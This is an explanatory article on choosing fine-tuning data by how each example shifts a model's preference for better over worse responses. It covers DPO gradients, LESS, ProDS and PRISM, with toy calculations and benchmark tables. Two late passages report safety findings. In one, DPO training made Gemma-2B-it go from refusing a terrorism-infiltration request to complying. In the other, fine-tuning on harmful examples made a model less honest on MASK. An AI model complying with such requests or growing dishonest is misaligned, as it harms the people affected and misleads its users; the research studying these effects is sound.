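# Selecting Fine-Tuning Data by Its Effect on a Model's Preference for Better Responses

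## Fine-tuning data, gradients and preference pairs

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained on a large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers requests, or to make a general assistant better at a particular kind of task. Public datasets contain far more training examples than most fine-tuning projects need, and some of those examples may make the model worse at the intended task. Data selection means choosing which examples to train on. In targeted data selection, the developer describes the task with a small set of sample prompts and picks training examples that should help the model respond to them.

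Most targeted methods select training examples that resemble good answers to the sample prompts. A newer group selects examples that would shift the model from worse answers towards better ones. Both start by calculating the probability a model assigns to a response and how that probability changes after one step of training on another example.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example is a prompt x with a response y, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to y after x. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

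π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of numbers below one, which is inconveniently small, so people usually work with its logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-likelihood is about −2.3. SFT trains the model to lower the loss, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, or about 2.3 in this example. The prompt's tokens normally add nothing to the loss. In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) write the loss with a weight on each token, and in SFT those weights select the positions that count.

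Long responses have low probabilities just because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and long responses have more of them. Many methods therefore divide the loss by the number of tokens, which gives 0.77 per token in the example. This division causes problems when a method uses the gradient of the loss.

A model's parameters, written θ, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a loss, written ∇ℓ, is a list of the same length, with one entry per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. To reduce the loss on an example z, the simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small step against the gradient:

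θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. A step on one example moves the parameters in the direction opposite to that example's gradient. Two examples may move the parameters in nearly the same direction, in unrelated directions, or in opposing directions.

### The selection problem

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. Given a pool of N candidate examples and a budget of B, the goal is to choose the B examples that give a model trained only on them the lowest expected loss on the target task. That loss can't be measured over the whole task, so the average loss on a small target set is used to estimate it.

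Much of this literature shares a set-up from *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which selects 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, or roughly 13,500. The pool draws on four public sources, some converted from older language-processing datasets and some with answers that people wrote freely. The target sets are tiny: 285 examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects; 69 for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles; and nine for TydiQA, which tests question answering in nine languages, with one example per language. The pool contains no obvious examples of these tasks. When Xia and colleagues trained directly on the target examples instead, performance fell drastically.

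Finding the best subset by trial and error is impractical, because the number of ways to pick 13,500 examples from 270,000 has more than 23,000 digits and each candidate subset would need its own training run. Practical methods score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones. They therefore need an estimate of how training on one example would change the target loss that takes little compute and doesn't require doing the training.

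### The effect of one training step

The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, the approximation of a curve by its tangent. Let z be a candidate and z′ a target example. If the parameters move from θ to θ′, the loss on z′ changes by approximately the gradient of that loss times the movement:

ℓ(z′; θ′) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ′ − θ)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. After one step of training on z, the movement θ′ − θ is −η ∇ℓ(z; θ). Putting that in gives

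ℓ(z′; θ′) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

A training step on z changes the loss on z′ by about minus the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. For example, suppose a toy model has two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01, and a target gradient of (3, −1). A candidate with gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 5, so a step on it should lower the target loss by about 0.05. A candidate with gradient (−1, 4) gives a dot product of −7, so a step on it should raise the loss by about 0.07. The formula applies even when the two examples differ in topic, format or language.

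Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turned this expansion into a general method called TracIn. They added up the one-step estimates over every step that used a given training example, and used the totals to find mislabelled images. To test the approximation, they compared the predicted and actual change in loss at each update for 100 test images, using a 240,000-parameter network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the approximation for single small steps on a small network. But the error grows with the square of the step size, and fine-tuning takes many steps on a far larger model, so a score from one point in training is a much rougher guide to the final model.

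The same paper notes that the formula also applies to an example the model has never trained on, where it estimates what a step on that example would have done at that moment. Selection depends on this because the model has not trained on the candidates in the pool.

The influence function, an older related method, places the inverse of the Hessian between the two gradients. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. The influence function approximates the effect of leaving the example out and fully retraining the model. For a large model, the Hessian is usually too big to compute and invert. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, follow a common practice and replace it with the identity matrix, which gives the plain dot product again. In this literature,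 "influence score" may mean either version.

### LESS

The preference-based methods build on LESS, which computes its target gradients from reference answers. Each target prompt has one response that counts as correct, and ∇ℓ(z′) is the gradient of the SFT loss on that response. Candidates rank high when a training step on them would make the reference answers more probable. Making this idea work required solving several problems, and the later methods reuse most of the solutions.

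Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. An example's effect on the parameters therefore no longer depends on its gradient alone. To account for this, Xia and colleagues replace the candidate's gradient with the update that Adam would make, written Γ(z; θ), and leave the target's gradient unchanged.

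Adam's running averages exist only once training has begun, and the model's later states depend on data that the method has not yet chosen. LESS therefore starts with a warm-up, in which it trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, after each pass. It then computes gradients at all four checkpoints.

Then there is length. The gradient of a long response, averaged over its tokens, tends to be smaller than that of a short one, because the token gradients partly cancel. Raw dot products turned out to favour short examples heavily, and results suffered. LESS uses cosine similarity instead, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors so that only direction counts. The score of candidate z for a target task is

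score(z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(target; θᵢ), Γ(z; θᵢ))

where i runs over the checkpoints and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in the pass that produced checkpoint i. If the target task has parts, such as the languages of TydiQA, the method averages the target gradients within each part, scores the candidate against every part, and keeps its best score. An example that helps with Bengali alone can still get in. The top 5% become the training set.

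To keep the vectors manageable, LESS uses LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, and takes gradients only for those parameters. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products.

Xia and colleagues compared the result with a random 5% and the whole pool, using Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The figures are scores on each benchmark, where higher is better.

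| Model and task | Whole pool | Random 5% | LESS 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, TydiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, TydiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B, TydiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 60.3 |
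| Mistral-7B, BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

LESS beat random selection every time, by between 0.6 and 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five of nine cases. The smallest gain, on MMLU with the 13-billion-parameter model, is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Given a single Bengali question-answering example, methods that match words or the model's internal representations selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as hate-speech detection. LESS selected an English example that tests the same skill as the target, answering a question from a given passage.

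Two years later, the evidence for LESS is mixed. Nayak and colleagues sorted a pool into ten groups by similarity to the target set, trained a model on 500 examples from each group, and repeated this for several ways of measuring similarity. Closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target set only when similarity was measured with LESS gradients, which is roughly what the method's derivation predicts. Task scores did not follow loss as closely. On four of five tasks, training on the nearest group according to an off-the-shelf sentence encoder gave a better score than training on the nearest group according to LESS, despite a much higher loss. Random subsets often matched or beat the selection methods as budgets grew.

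Xia and colleagues had listed this among their limitations, since a lower loss on reference answers does not always mean better answers. They also listed a limitation of every method in this family, that scoring examples one at a time misses how they interact. Two copies of a useful example both score high, although the second probably adds little.

### Chosen and rejected responses

The expansion above works for any target quantity with a gradient, not just the loss on a reference answer, and Xia and colleagues suggested trying others. The relevant alternative here is a loss on preference pairs. A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response. The marking is only relative, so neither response has to be correct or even good.

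The standard loss on such pairs comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier practice took two stages. Developers first trained a separate reward model to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed copy of itself, the reference model. A coefficient β set the strength of the penalty. (The reference model has nothing to do with reference answers; the shared word is an accident.)

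The reward model rested on a simple assumption, the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives one half at zero. Rafailov and colleagues worked out which language model would be optimal under the penalised objective, and then solved the equation backwards for the reward. The reward of a response y equals

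β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward second term cancels in the difference r₁ − r₂. What remains contains only the log-likelihoods of the two responses under the model and under its fixed copy:

m = β log( π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x) ) − β log( π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x) )

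This quantity, m, is the implicit reward margin, which measures how much further the model has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one since the two copies were identical. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair is −log σ(m), so a larger margin means a smaller loss. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-likelihoods, so it can fall even when both responses become less probable. Suppose β is 0.1. If the chosen response's log-likelihood has risen from −40 under the reference model to −35, and the rejected response's has fallen from −42 to −47, the margin is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1 and the loss is about 0.31. The margin and loss are the same if the chosen response's log-likelihood has fallen from −40 to −44 and the rejected response's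 from −42 to −56.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

Write g for the gradient of a response's log-likelihood, that is, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the response more probable. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the gradient of m is β (g_chosen − g_rejected), because the reference model is fixed and contributes nothing. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

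∇L_DPO = −β (1 − σ(m)) (g_chosen − g_rejected)

The last factor is the preference direction for the pair. A training step goes against the gradient, so the minus sign in front means that the step follows g_chosen − g_rejected, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Features the two responses share, such as language, layout or topic, tend to push the parameters in similar ways, so they largely cancel in the difference.

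The factor 1 − σ(m) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the model already separates the pair. At a margin of −2, which means the model has moved the wrong way, the weight is 0.88. At a margin of 4 it is about 0.02, and the pair has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of their method without this weight could make the model degenerate. When training begins, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every margin is zero and every weight is one half. Weights computed at that point can't be used to identify which pairs are hard for the model.

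The coefficient β scales the whole gradient and also appears inside the margin m. To raise m by 1, the log-likelihood gap between the two responses must widen by 10 when β is 0.1, but only by 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore makes the weight shrink sooner, and the model stays closer to its reference copy.

This gradient can now take the place of the reference-answer gradient in the one-step estimate. The candidate z is still an ordinary SFT example, and the gradient of its loss is −g_z, where g_z is the gradient of its response's log-likelihood. One step of SFT on z changes the DPO loss on a target pair by about

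−η β (1 − σ(m)) (g_chosen − g_rejected) · g_z

A step on z lowers the loss when g_z has a larger dot product with g_chosen than with g_rejected, which means the step would raise the log-likelihood of the better response more than that of the worse one. A candidate that raises both equally scores zero, however closely it resembles the task. The selection methods in *ProDS* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both build on differences of this kind but weight the pairs differently.

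## Why aim at a better response and not at a reference answer

A reference-answer score estimates how much a training step on a candidate example would raise the probability of one given answer, while a preference score estimates how much the step would raise the probability of a better response relative to a worse one. The two scores can rank the same candidates in opposite orders, because a step that makes a good answer more likely often makes a mediocre answer to the same prompt more likely too.

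### Deriving the preference score

For one target pair, let the gap be the difference in log-likelihood between the two responses:

G = log π(y_chosen | x) − log π(y_rejected | x)

The gap is the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one, so adding 0.1 to it raises the odds by about 10%. The implicit reward margin is β times how much the gap has grown since the model and its fixed copy were identical.

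The gradient of the gap is g_chosen − g_rejected, the preference direction. One step of SFT on a candidate response y moves the parameters by η g_y. The first-order expansion then gives

change in G ≈ η g_y · (g_chosen − g_rejected)

With several target pairs, the simplest choice is to average their preference directions and score each candidate by its dot product with the average. At the start of DPO, when every pair has a weight of one half, this ranks candidates exactly as the DPO loss would.

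A toy model has two parameters, one for the topic of the prompt and one for the quality of the answer. Both responses in the target pair are on topic but differ in quality, so g_chosen = (4, 1) and g_rejected = (4, −1). Candidate A, with gradient (3, 0), is on topic and neutral in quality. Candidate B, with gradient (1, 1), is less related to the topic but better written. The learning rate is 0.01.

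| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-likelihood of the chosen response | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Change in log-likelihood of the rejected response | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Change in the gap | 0 | +0.02 |
| Cosine with g_chosen | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Cosine with g_chosen − g_rejected | 0 | 0.71 |

Ranking by similarity to the chosen answer puts A first, because the topic makes up most of that answer's gradient. The topic cancels in the preference direction, which is (0, 2), so ranking by similarity to that direction puts B first. Training on A would make both responses more likely without strengthening the model's preference for the better one.

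### What cancels in a real model

Real gradients have no separate coordinates for topic and quality, and how much the two responses' gradients cancel depends on the text. Before the first token where the responses differ, both have the same context and next token, so their token gradients are identical and cancel exactly. After that token, a word that appears in both responses has a different context in each, so its gradients cancel only partly.

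Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect on 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. In five models of between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of the difference vector were close to zero, compared with between 4% and 20% for the gradient of the chosen response alone. Scaling could explain some of that gap, because they multiply the difference by β, which is usually well below one, but not the single gradient. They add that the gradients of responses with no overlap, such as two on different topics or in different formats, would not cancel.

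A difference in length can also keep the topic component from cancelling. The log-likelihood of a response sums over its tokens, so a chosen response twice as long as the rejected one has roughly twice the gradient. In the toy model, the chosen response's gradient becomes (8, 2), and subtracting (4, −1) leaves (4, 3), which is again mostly topic. Lin and colleagues avoid this in PRISM by averaging each target response's gradient over its tokens, so their score estimates the change in the gap between the two responses' per-token log-likelihoods.

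Any systematic difference between the preferred and rejected responses stays in the direction, whether or not the developer wanted it. Guo and colleagues found that, on one set of open-ended test prompts, the responses GPT-4 preferred were 7% shorter than the ones it rejected. The training examples that ProDS ranked highest also had shorter responses than those picked by a rival method. To test whether the method was selecting only for length, the researchers rebuilt the selection with the longest possible responses on similar subjects. The model fine-tuned on this new selection performed about as well as the original, so the scores must have reflected something besides length.

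### The case against a single reference answer

A request for advice or an explanation has many good replies, and the dataset happens to include one of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, point out that a high loss on that reply may reflect only a difference in format, tone or style of reasoning. If a model moves from the reference's phrasing to another good one, its reference loss rises even though no user would notice.

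Guo and colleagues also note that developers often judge a model on open-ended tasks by asking which of two responses is better, and they see no reason to leave that information out of data selection. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) follows the usual evaluation procedure, which uses no reference answer. It compares a model fine-tuned on a selected 10% of the data with one fine-tuned on all of it. Both models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini picks the better answer, reading each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards the first or second position. But matching the selection to the evaluation has a drawback. ProDS uses GPT-4 both to label its target pairs and to judge its open-ended results, so part of any gain may be a better fit to GPT-4's preferences.

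Another reason not to aim at a reference answer is that reference loss is only weakly linked to task performance, as both Xia and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues observed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric*, explain that selection methods use the loss anyway because the measures developers care about usually have no gradient. In their example, a generated program either passes its tests or fails, so a tiny change in the model's parameters either leaves the result unchanged or flips it.

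*NICE* gets around this by using a policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. It samples responses from the model, scores them, and weights each response's gradient by its score. If a reward model supplies the scores, *NICE* needs no reference answers. The preference direction is also a policy gradient, estimated from two samples, when the model itself produced both responses. Suppose one response scores 1 and the other 0. A common form of the policy gradient weights each gradient by its score minus the average score, here +½ and −½, so the sum is proportional to the preference direction, g_chosen − g_rejected.

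### Facts and option letters

These arguments are strongest for open-ended writing and much weaker when the answer is a letter from A to D. The probabilities of the four letters sum to nearly one, so a training step that makes the right letter more likely has to make the wrong ones, taken together, less likely. Training on the reference answer therefore already favors the right letter over the wrong ones, and specifying a rejected letter adds little. Free text has no such constraint in practice, so the probability of a good paragraph can rise together with the probabilities of many slightly worse versions.

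Guo and colleagues give much the same explanation for ProDS's small gain on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. MMLU answers are option labels, so a preference between two of them carries little information, while a preference between BBH answers carries more because they contain written reasoning. With Llama-2-7B, ProDS scored 50.8 on MMLU against 50.2 for LESS, 56.6 against 56.2 on TydiQA, and 43.1 against 41.5 on BBH.

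The order fits, but the gains are small. Xia and colleagues reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points between repeated runs of LESS on these tasks, so only the BBH gain clearly exceeds the noise. Guo and colleagues also ran the comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model, and the gain was again largest on BBH, at 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 on each of the other tasks.

PRISM provides a second test, since it uses a preference direction on the same pool and 5% budget. The table gives averages over three runs. TyDi QA scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

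| Model | MMLU, LESS | MMLU, PRISM | TyDi QA, LESS | TyDi QA, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1 | 45.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3 | 54.4 | 52.1 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 74.1 | 70.2 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 | 70.9 |

The preference direction didn't improve results on MMLU, which supports the argument about letters. TyDi QA fits that argument less well. Its answers are short facts copied from a passage, so a pair of them should also carry little beyond correctness, yet PRISM gained on all four models. On BBH, where written reasoning ought to help, PRISM did worse than LESS on both Llama 2 models and better on the other two. PRISM differs from LESS in more than the use of pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairs. Lin and colleagues also tested IF-Guide, an earlier method that contrasts positive with negative responses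 but lacks PRISM's weights. It beat LESS on TyDi QA with three of the four models, so the contrast itself probably accounts for some of the gain. Whether a task suits preference pairs evidently depends on more than whether its answers are essays or facts.

### Losing the topic

Cancelling what the two responses share may also discard something useful. In the toy model, a candidate that is well written but entirely off topic would have gradient (0, 1). Its cosine with the preference direction would be 1, the highest possible, so it would outrank candidate B. That ranking would be right if quality were one direction common to all subjects. But a model that lacks knowledge of a subject needs examples about that subject, and when both responses in a pair display the knowledge, teaching it does not raise a candidate's score.

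The same goes for format. LESS drew mostly on converted language-processing datasets when the target was MMLU, and on chain-of-thought data, which includes written-out reasoning, when the target was BBH. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the format of the answers in each benchmark. A base model may well need to learn to answer an exam question with a letter, but the difference between "B" and "C" doesn't teach this, because both are letters. This could be why PRISM scored slightly below random selection on MMLU with Llama-2-7B, at 45.4 against 45.7. But it did better than random selection with Llama-2-13B, which is also a base model.

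In practice, the preference direction keeps some of the subject matter of the prompts it comes from, because what makes a medical answer better is different from what makes a poem better. Guo and colleagues plotted the instructions that ProDS selected and measured their average distance from the test prompts. It was 67, against 86 for IFD, a method that ranks examples by how hard their responses are to produce and ignores the target task. This is weak evidence, because almost any targeted method should select examples closer to the target than IFD does, and t-SNE, the plotting technique they used, distorts long distances. A comparison with LESS would be a better test of what the subtraction loses.

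### Scoring how far answers diverge

Li, Wang and colleagues accept the objection to single reference answers but propose a different method, answer-divergence selection. It selects prompts on which the model's own answers vary most, and uses neither target prompts nor judgements of which response is better.

For each prompt in the pool, the model writes five answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. The method turns each answer into a vector by averaging the model's internal activations over the answer's tokens and the last four layers, and scales the vector to length one. If μ is the mean of the five vectors, the spread is

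D = 1 − |μ|²

which is zero when all the answers coincide. A second quantity, I, is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction. It is zero when the answers differ along a single line. The score is 0.6 D + 0.4 I.

In a simplified example with three answers, if two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, D is 0.44, I is 0 and the score is 0.27. If all three are at right angles, D is 0.67, I is 0.5 and the score is 0.6. The method sorts the prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning and takes the highest-scoring prompts from each, to keep the selection from concentrating on a few subjects.

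Li and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools and fine-tuned two models on them. In all six combinations of pool and model, their method's average score across six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding beat those of seven other selection methods, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. On one pool of 52,000 examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.9 with their selection, 47.2 with the whole pool and 46.1 with a random 10,000.

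The result depends heavily on the settings. With 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000, the average on that pool dropped to about the level of random selection. With D or I alone, it fell below that level. The chosen settings did carry over to the other pools and the other model, but a developer with different data would have to tune them again. The seven competing methods did not include LESS or any preference-based method.

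Divergence also doesn't separate good variety from bad. Five sound answers in different styles may diverge as much as five different mistakes, and in either case the model trains on the one response stored in the dataset. The method therefore doesn't use the reference answer for scoring but still trains the model on it. A preference pair takes more work to obtain because someone has to judge it, but it also shows which way the model should move.

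### Where the estimate stops holding

Like any one-step estimate, the preference score becomes less reliable as training changes the gradients, which change most at the beginning. When Xia and colleagues scored the pool with gradients from Llama-2-7B before any warm-up, training on the selected data gave an average of 46.2 on their three benchmarks, barely above the 46.0 from random selection. With the warm-up, the average was 49.3. One alternative is to differentiate through the entire training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) does this for the same pool, and its selections beat LESS's on MMLU and BBH, though it still targets the loss on reference answers.

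Interactions between examples add further error. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) studied these interactions in DPO. An update on a single pair behaved as expected, but training on many pairs together caused interference, because the gradient from one pair also changed the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs. This may be one reason why chosen responses lose probability.

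That loss of probability is the most awkward problem, because it can occur even when the estimate is accurate. Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308 and that of the rejected ones fell from −259 to −437, so the gap grew from 12 to 129. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier reports of this tendency.

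The two-parameter model shows how it happens. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_chosen − g_rejected, so it changes the log-likelihood of the chosen response in proportion to

g_chosen · (g_chosen − g_rejected) = |g_chosen|² − g_chosen · g_rejected

The change in the chosen response is negative when the two gradients are similar and the rejected one is larger. For example, if g_chosen is (4, 1) and g_rejected is (5, −1), the chosen response changes by −2 units and the rejected one by −7, so the gap widens by 5. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a more general analysis of DPO. It also shows a training run in which the chosen response gains probability slowly at first and then loses it, while the rejected response declines throughout.

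The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), it moves towards responses unlike those in the training data. This can be dangerous. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case found by Razin and colleagues, in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. After DPO training moved probability away from refusals, the model complied.

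All of this evidence comes from training with DPO, which directly lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. Selection for SFT uses the preference direction only to rank candidates, and training then raises the likelihood of the selected responses, so the danger is smaller. But the ranking can still favor examples that make the chosen response less likely. In the original example, a candidate with gradient (−1, 1) widens the gap by 0.02, as much as candidate B, and has the same cosine of 0.71. But B raises the log-likelihood of both target responses, while the other candidate lowers that of the chosen response by 0.03 and that of the rejected response by 0.05. Real pools do contain examples that work against good answers. Xia and colleagues found candidates whose gradients opposed those of the reference answers for TydiQA and BBH, though none for MMLU. A developer who stores the two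 target gradients separately can screen out such candidates by also requiring a positive dot product with g_chosen.

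## Building the pairs that define better and worse

Before computing any gradients, a developer has to choose target prompts, obtain two responses to each and decide which response is better. Mistakes here affect every score, because the method measures the whole candidate pool against the same few pairs.

### Choosing prompts

For open-ended tasks, Guo and colleagues took only 18 to 36 prompts from each of five test sets. If a set was divided into categories, they took two prompts from each; WizardLM, for example, has 18 categories. Otherwise they took a random 10% of the prompts.

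A random draw of that size can easily miss part of a task. If 5% of the prompts call for a certain skill, a random sample of 18 will include none of them about 40% of the time, and the preference direction will then carry no information about that skill. Sampling by category helps if the developer knows the categories. Lin and colleagues similarly warn that when PRISM's target examples leave out part of the intended behaviour, the selection may favour only the parts the examples cover.

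The target prompts should also be separate from the final test. Guo and colleagues apparently left their 36 target prompts in the WizardLM test, since the wins, ties and losses they report add up to all 218 of its prompts. The models never trained on those 36 prompts, but their training data was selected with those prompts as the target, which may have raised the result slightly.

### Responses the model could have written

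A useful pair contrasts two responses the model might write. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Steering Optimization* that preference training needs correct labels and rejected responses that the model is fairly likely to produce. Pushing a model away from something it would almost never write teaches it little. The same probably holds for data selection. If the rejected response has faults the model doesn't have, selection would probably favour examples that correct nothing.

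Asking the same model for a good answer and a bad one can produce a pair without a judge, because the instruction behind each answer determines its label. But a model told to write badly tends to produce answers unlike its usual ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore train a separate copy of the model whose "bad" answers stay close to the model's ordinary output.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed set of rival answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if length had no effect. A Llama 3 8B model started at 20.6%. DPO on existing pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, raised it to 22.0%. Plain good-and-bad prompting raised it to 29.5%, and the trained generator raised it to 35.0%. These results are evidence about preference training, not data selection,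 and the method relied on a much larger model to write the instructions.

### ProDS: two copies and an outside judge

Guo and colleagues get plausible responses by fine-tuning the same base model twice on different data. Both copies answer each target prompt, GPT-4 scores the two answers, and the higher-scoring one is labeled better. The model that will be fine-tuned is used only to compute the gradients, not to label the answers. ProDS groups the pairs by which copy gave the better answer, and uses one group to define a direction to approach and the other to define a direction to avoid.

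The published rule covers only unequal scores, so anyone using the method has to decide how to handle ties. Dropping them is the safest choice, because forcing a winner between tied responses adds a direction that reflects no real preference.

Guo and colleagues built the pairs in three ways to test whether the choice of copies matters, using Llama-3.2-1B and Alpaca, a public set of 52,002 training examples. Each time, they selected 10% of Alpaca, fine-tuned the model on it, and compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on all of Alpaca. They calculated the winning score by subtracting losses from wins, dividing by the number of comparisons, and adding 1, so a score of 1 means equal wins and losses.

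| Training data of first copy | Training data of second copy | Wins, ties, losses | Winning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | All of Alpaca | 73, 79, 66 | 1.03 |
| Top 10% by IFD | All of Alpaca | 72, 87, 59 | 1.05 |
| All of Alpaca | Random 10% | 74, 84, 60 | 1.06 |

(The counts in the second row actually give 1.06.) Guo and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of copies. All three versions did far better than a random 10%, which scored 0.75. But with 218 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test could only have detected a large difference between the three versions. It also used the same base model and judge throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different judge.

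For tasks with known answers, ProDS builds pairs without GPT-4's scores. On BBH and TyDiQA, the reference answer is the chosen response and a wrong answer from the model is the rejected one, so a prompt that the model already answers correctly yields no pair. This matters for TyDiQA, which has only nine prompts. On MMLU, the rejected response is another option picked at random. Guo and colleagues write that they use the full text of the options to give the pair more meaning, but their printed example contrasts only the letters B and A.

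ProDS also needs a second kind of pair for its warm-up. After a short round of SFT, the model goes through a round of DPO on prompts from the training pool. The chosen response is the one stored in the dataset, and the rejected response is the model's own output. GPT-4 only checks whether the two agree, and ProDS discards the pairs in which they do.

The warm-up pairs assume that the stored answer is the best one, an assumption that preference pairs were meant to avoid. If the model writes a better answer, the warm-up trains it to prefer the worse one. This error may be common in Alpaca, because a language model wrote its responses too. Although the warm-up pairs don't define the target, they change the model whose gradients ProDS measures.

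### PRISM: before and after fine-tuning

PRISM's best-documented pairs come from a safety experiment in which Lin and colleagues looked for the training examples that had made a model less honest. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of sound and harmful examples and tested it before and after on MASK, an honesty benchmark. They then collected the questions on which its behaviour had become worse. Each pair consists of the model's responses to one of these questions before and after fine-tuning.

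The method needs no judge beyond the benchmark's own scoring. Both responses come from nearly the same model, so the contrast between them should reflect what the fine-tuning changed. But a question that the model answered dishonestly both before and after fine-tuning yields no pair, and the pairs won't cover faults that MASK doesn't test for. The developer also can't build any pairs until fine-tuning has damaged the model.

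Some of the changes may be due to chance. With 1% harmful examples about mathematics in the mixture, the dishonesty rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 53.3% to 48.5%. The model improved on more questions than it got worse on, and some of the questions where it got worse may have flipped for reasons unrelated to the harmful examples. Sampling several responses to each question before and after training, and keeping only the questions with a consistent change, would make the pairs more reliable.

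Lin and colleagues don't specify where the rejected responses for the general benchmarks came from. That makes PRISM's results on MMLU, BBH and TyDi QA harder to reproduce and to compare with those of ProDS.

### Labels from the model's likelihoods

Some methods use the model itself to determine which response is better. The simplest marks the response with the higher likelihood as chosen. This takes almost no compute, but likelihood is a poor guide to quality because it only measures how probable the model is to write a response.

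Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, tested this on eight sets of labelled pairs. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters ranked the preferred response higher 56% to 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

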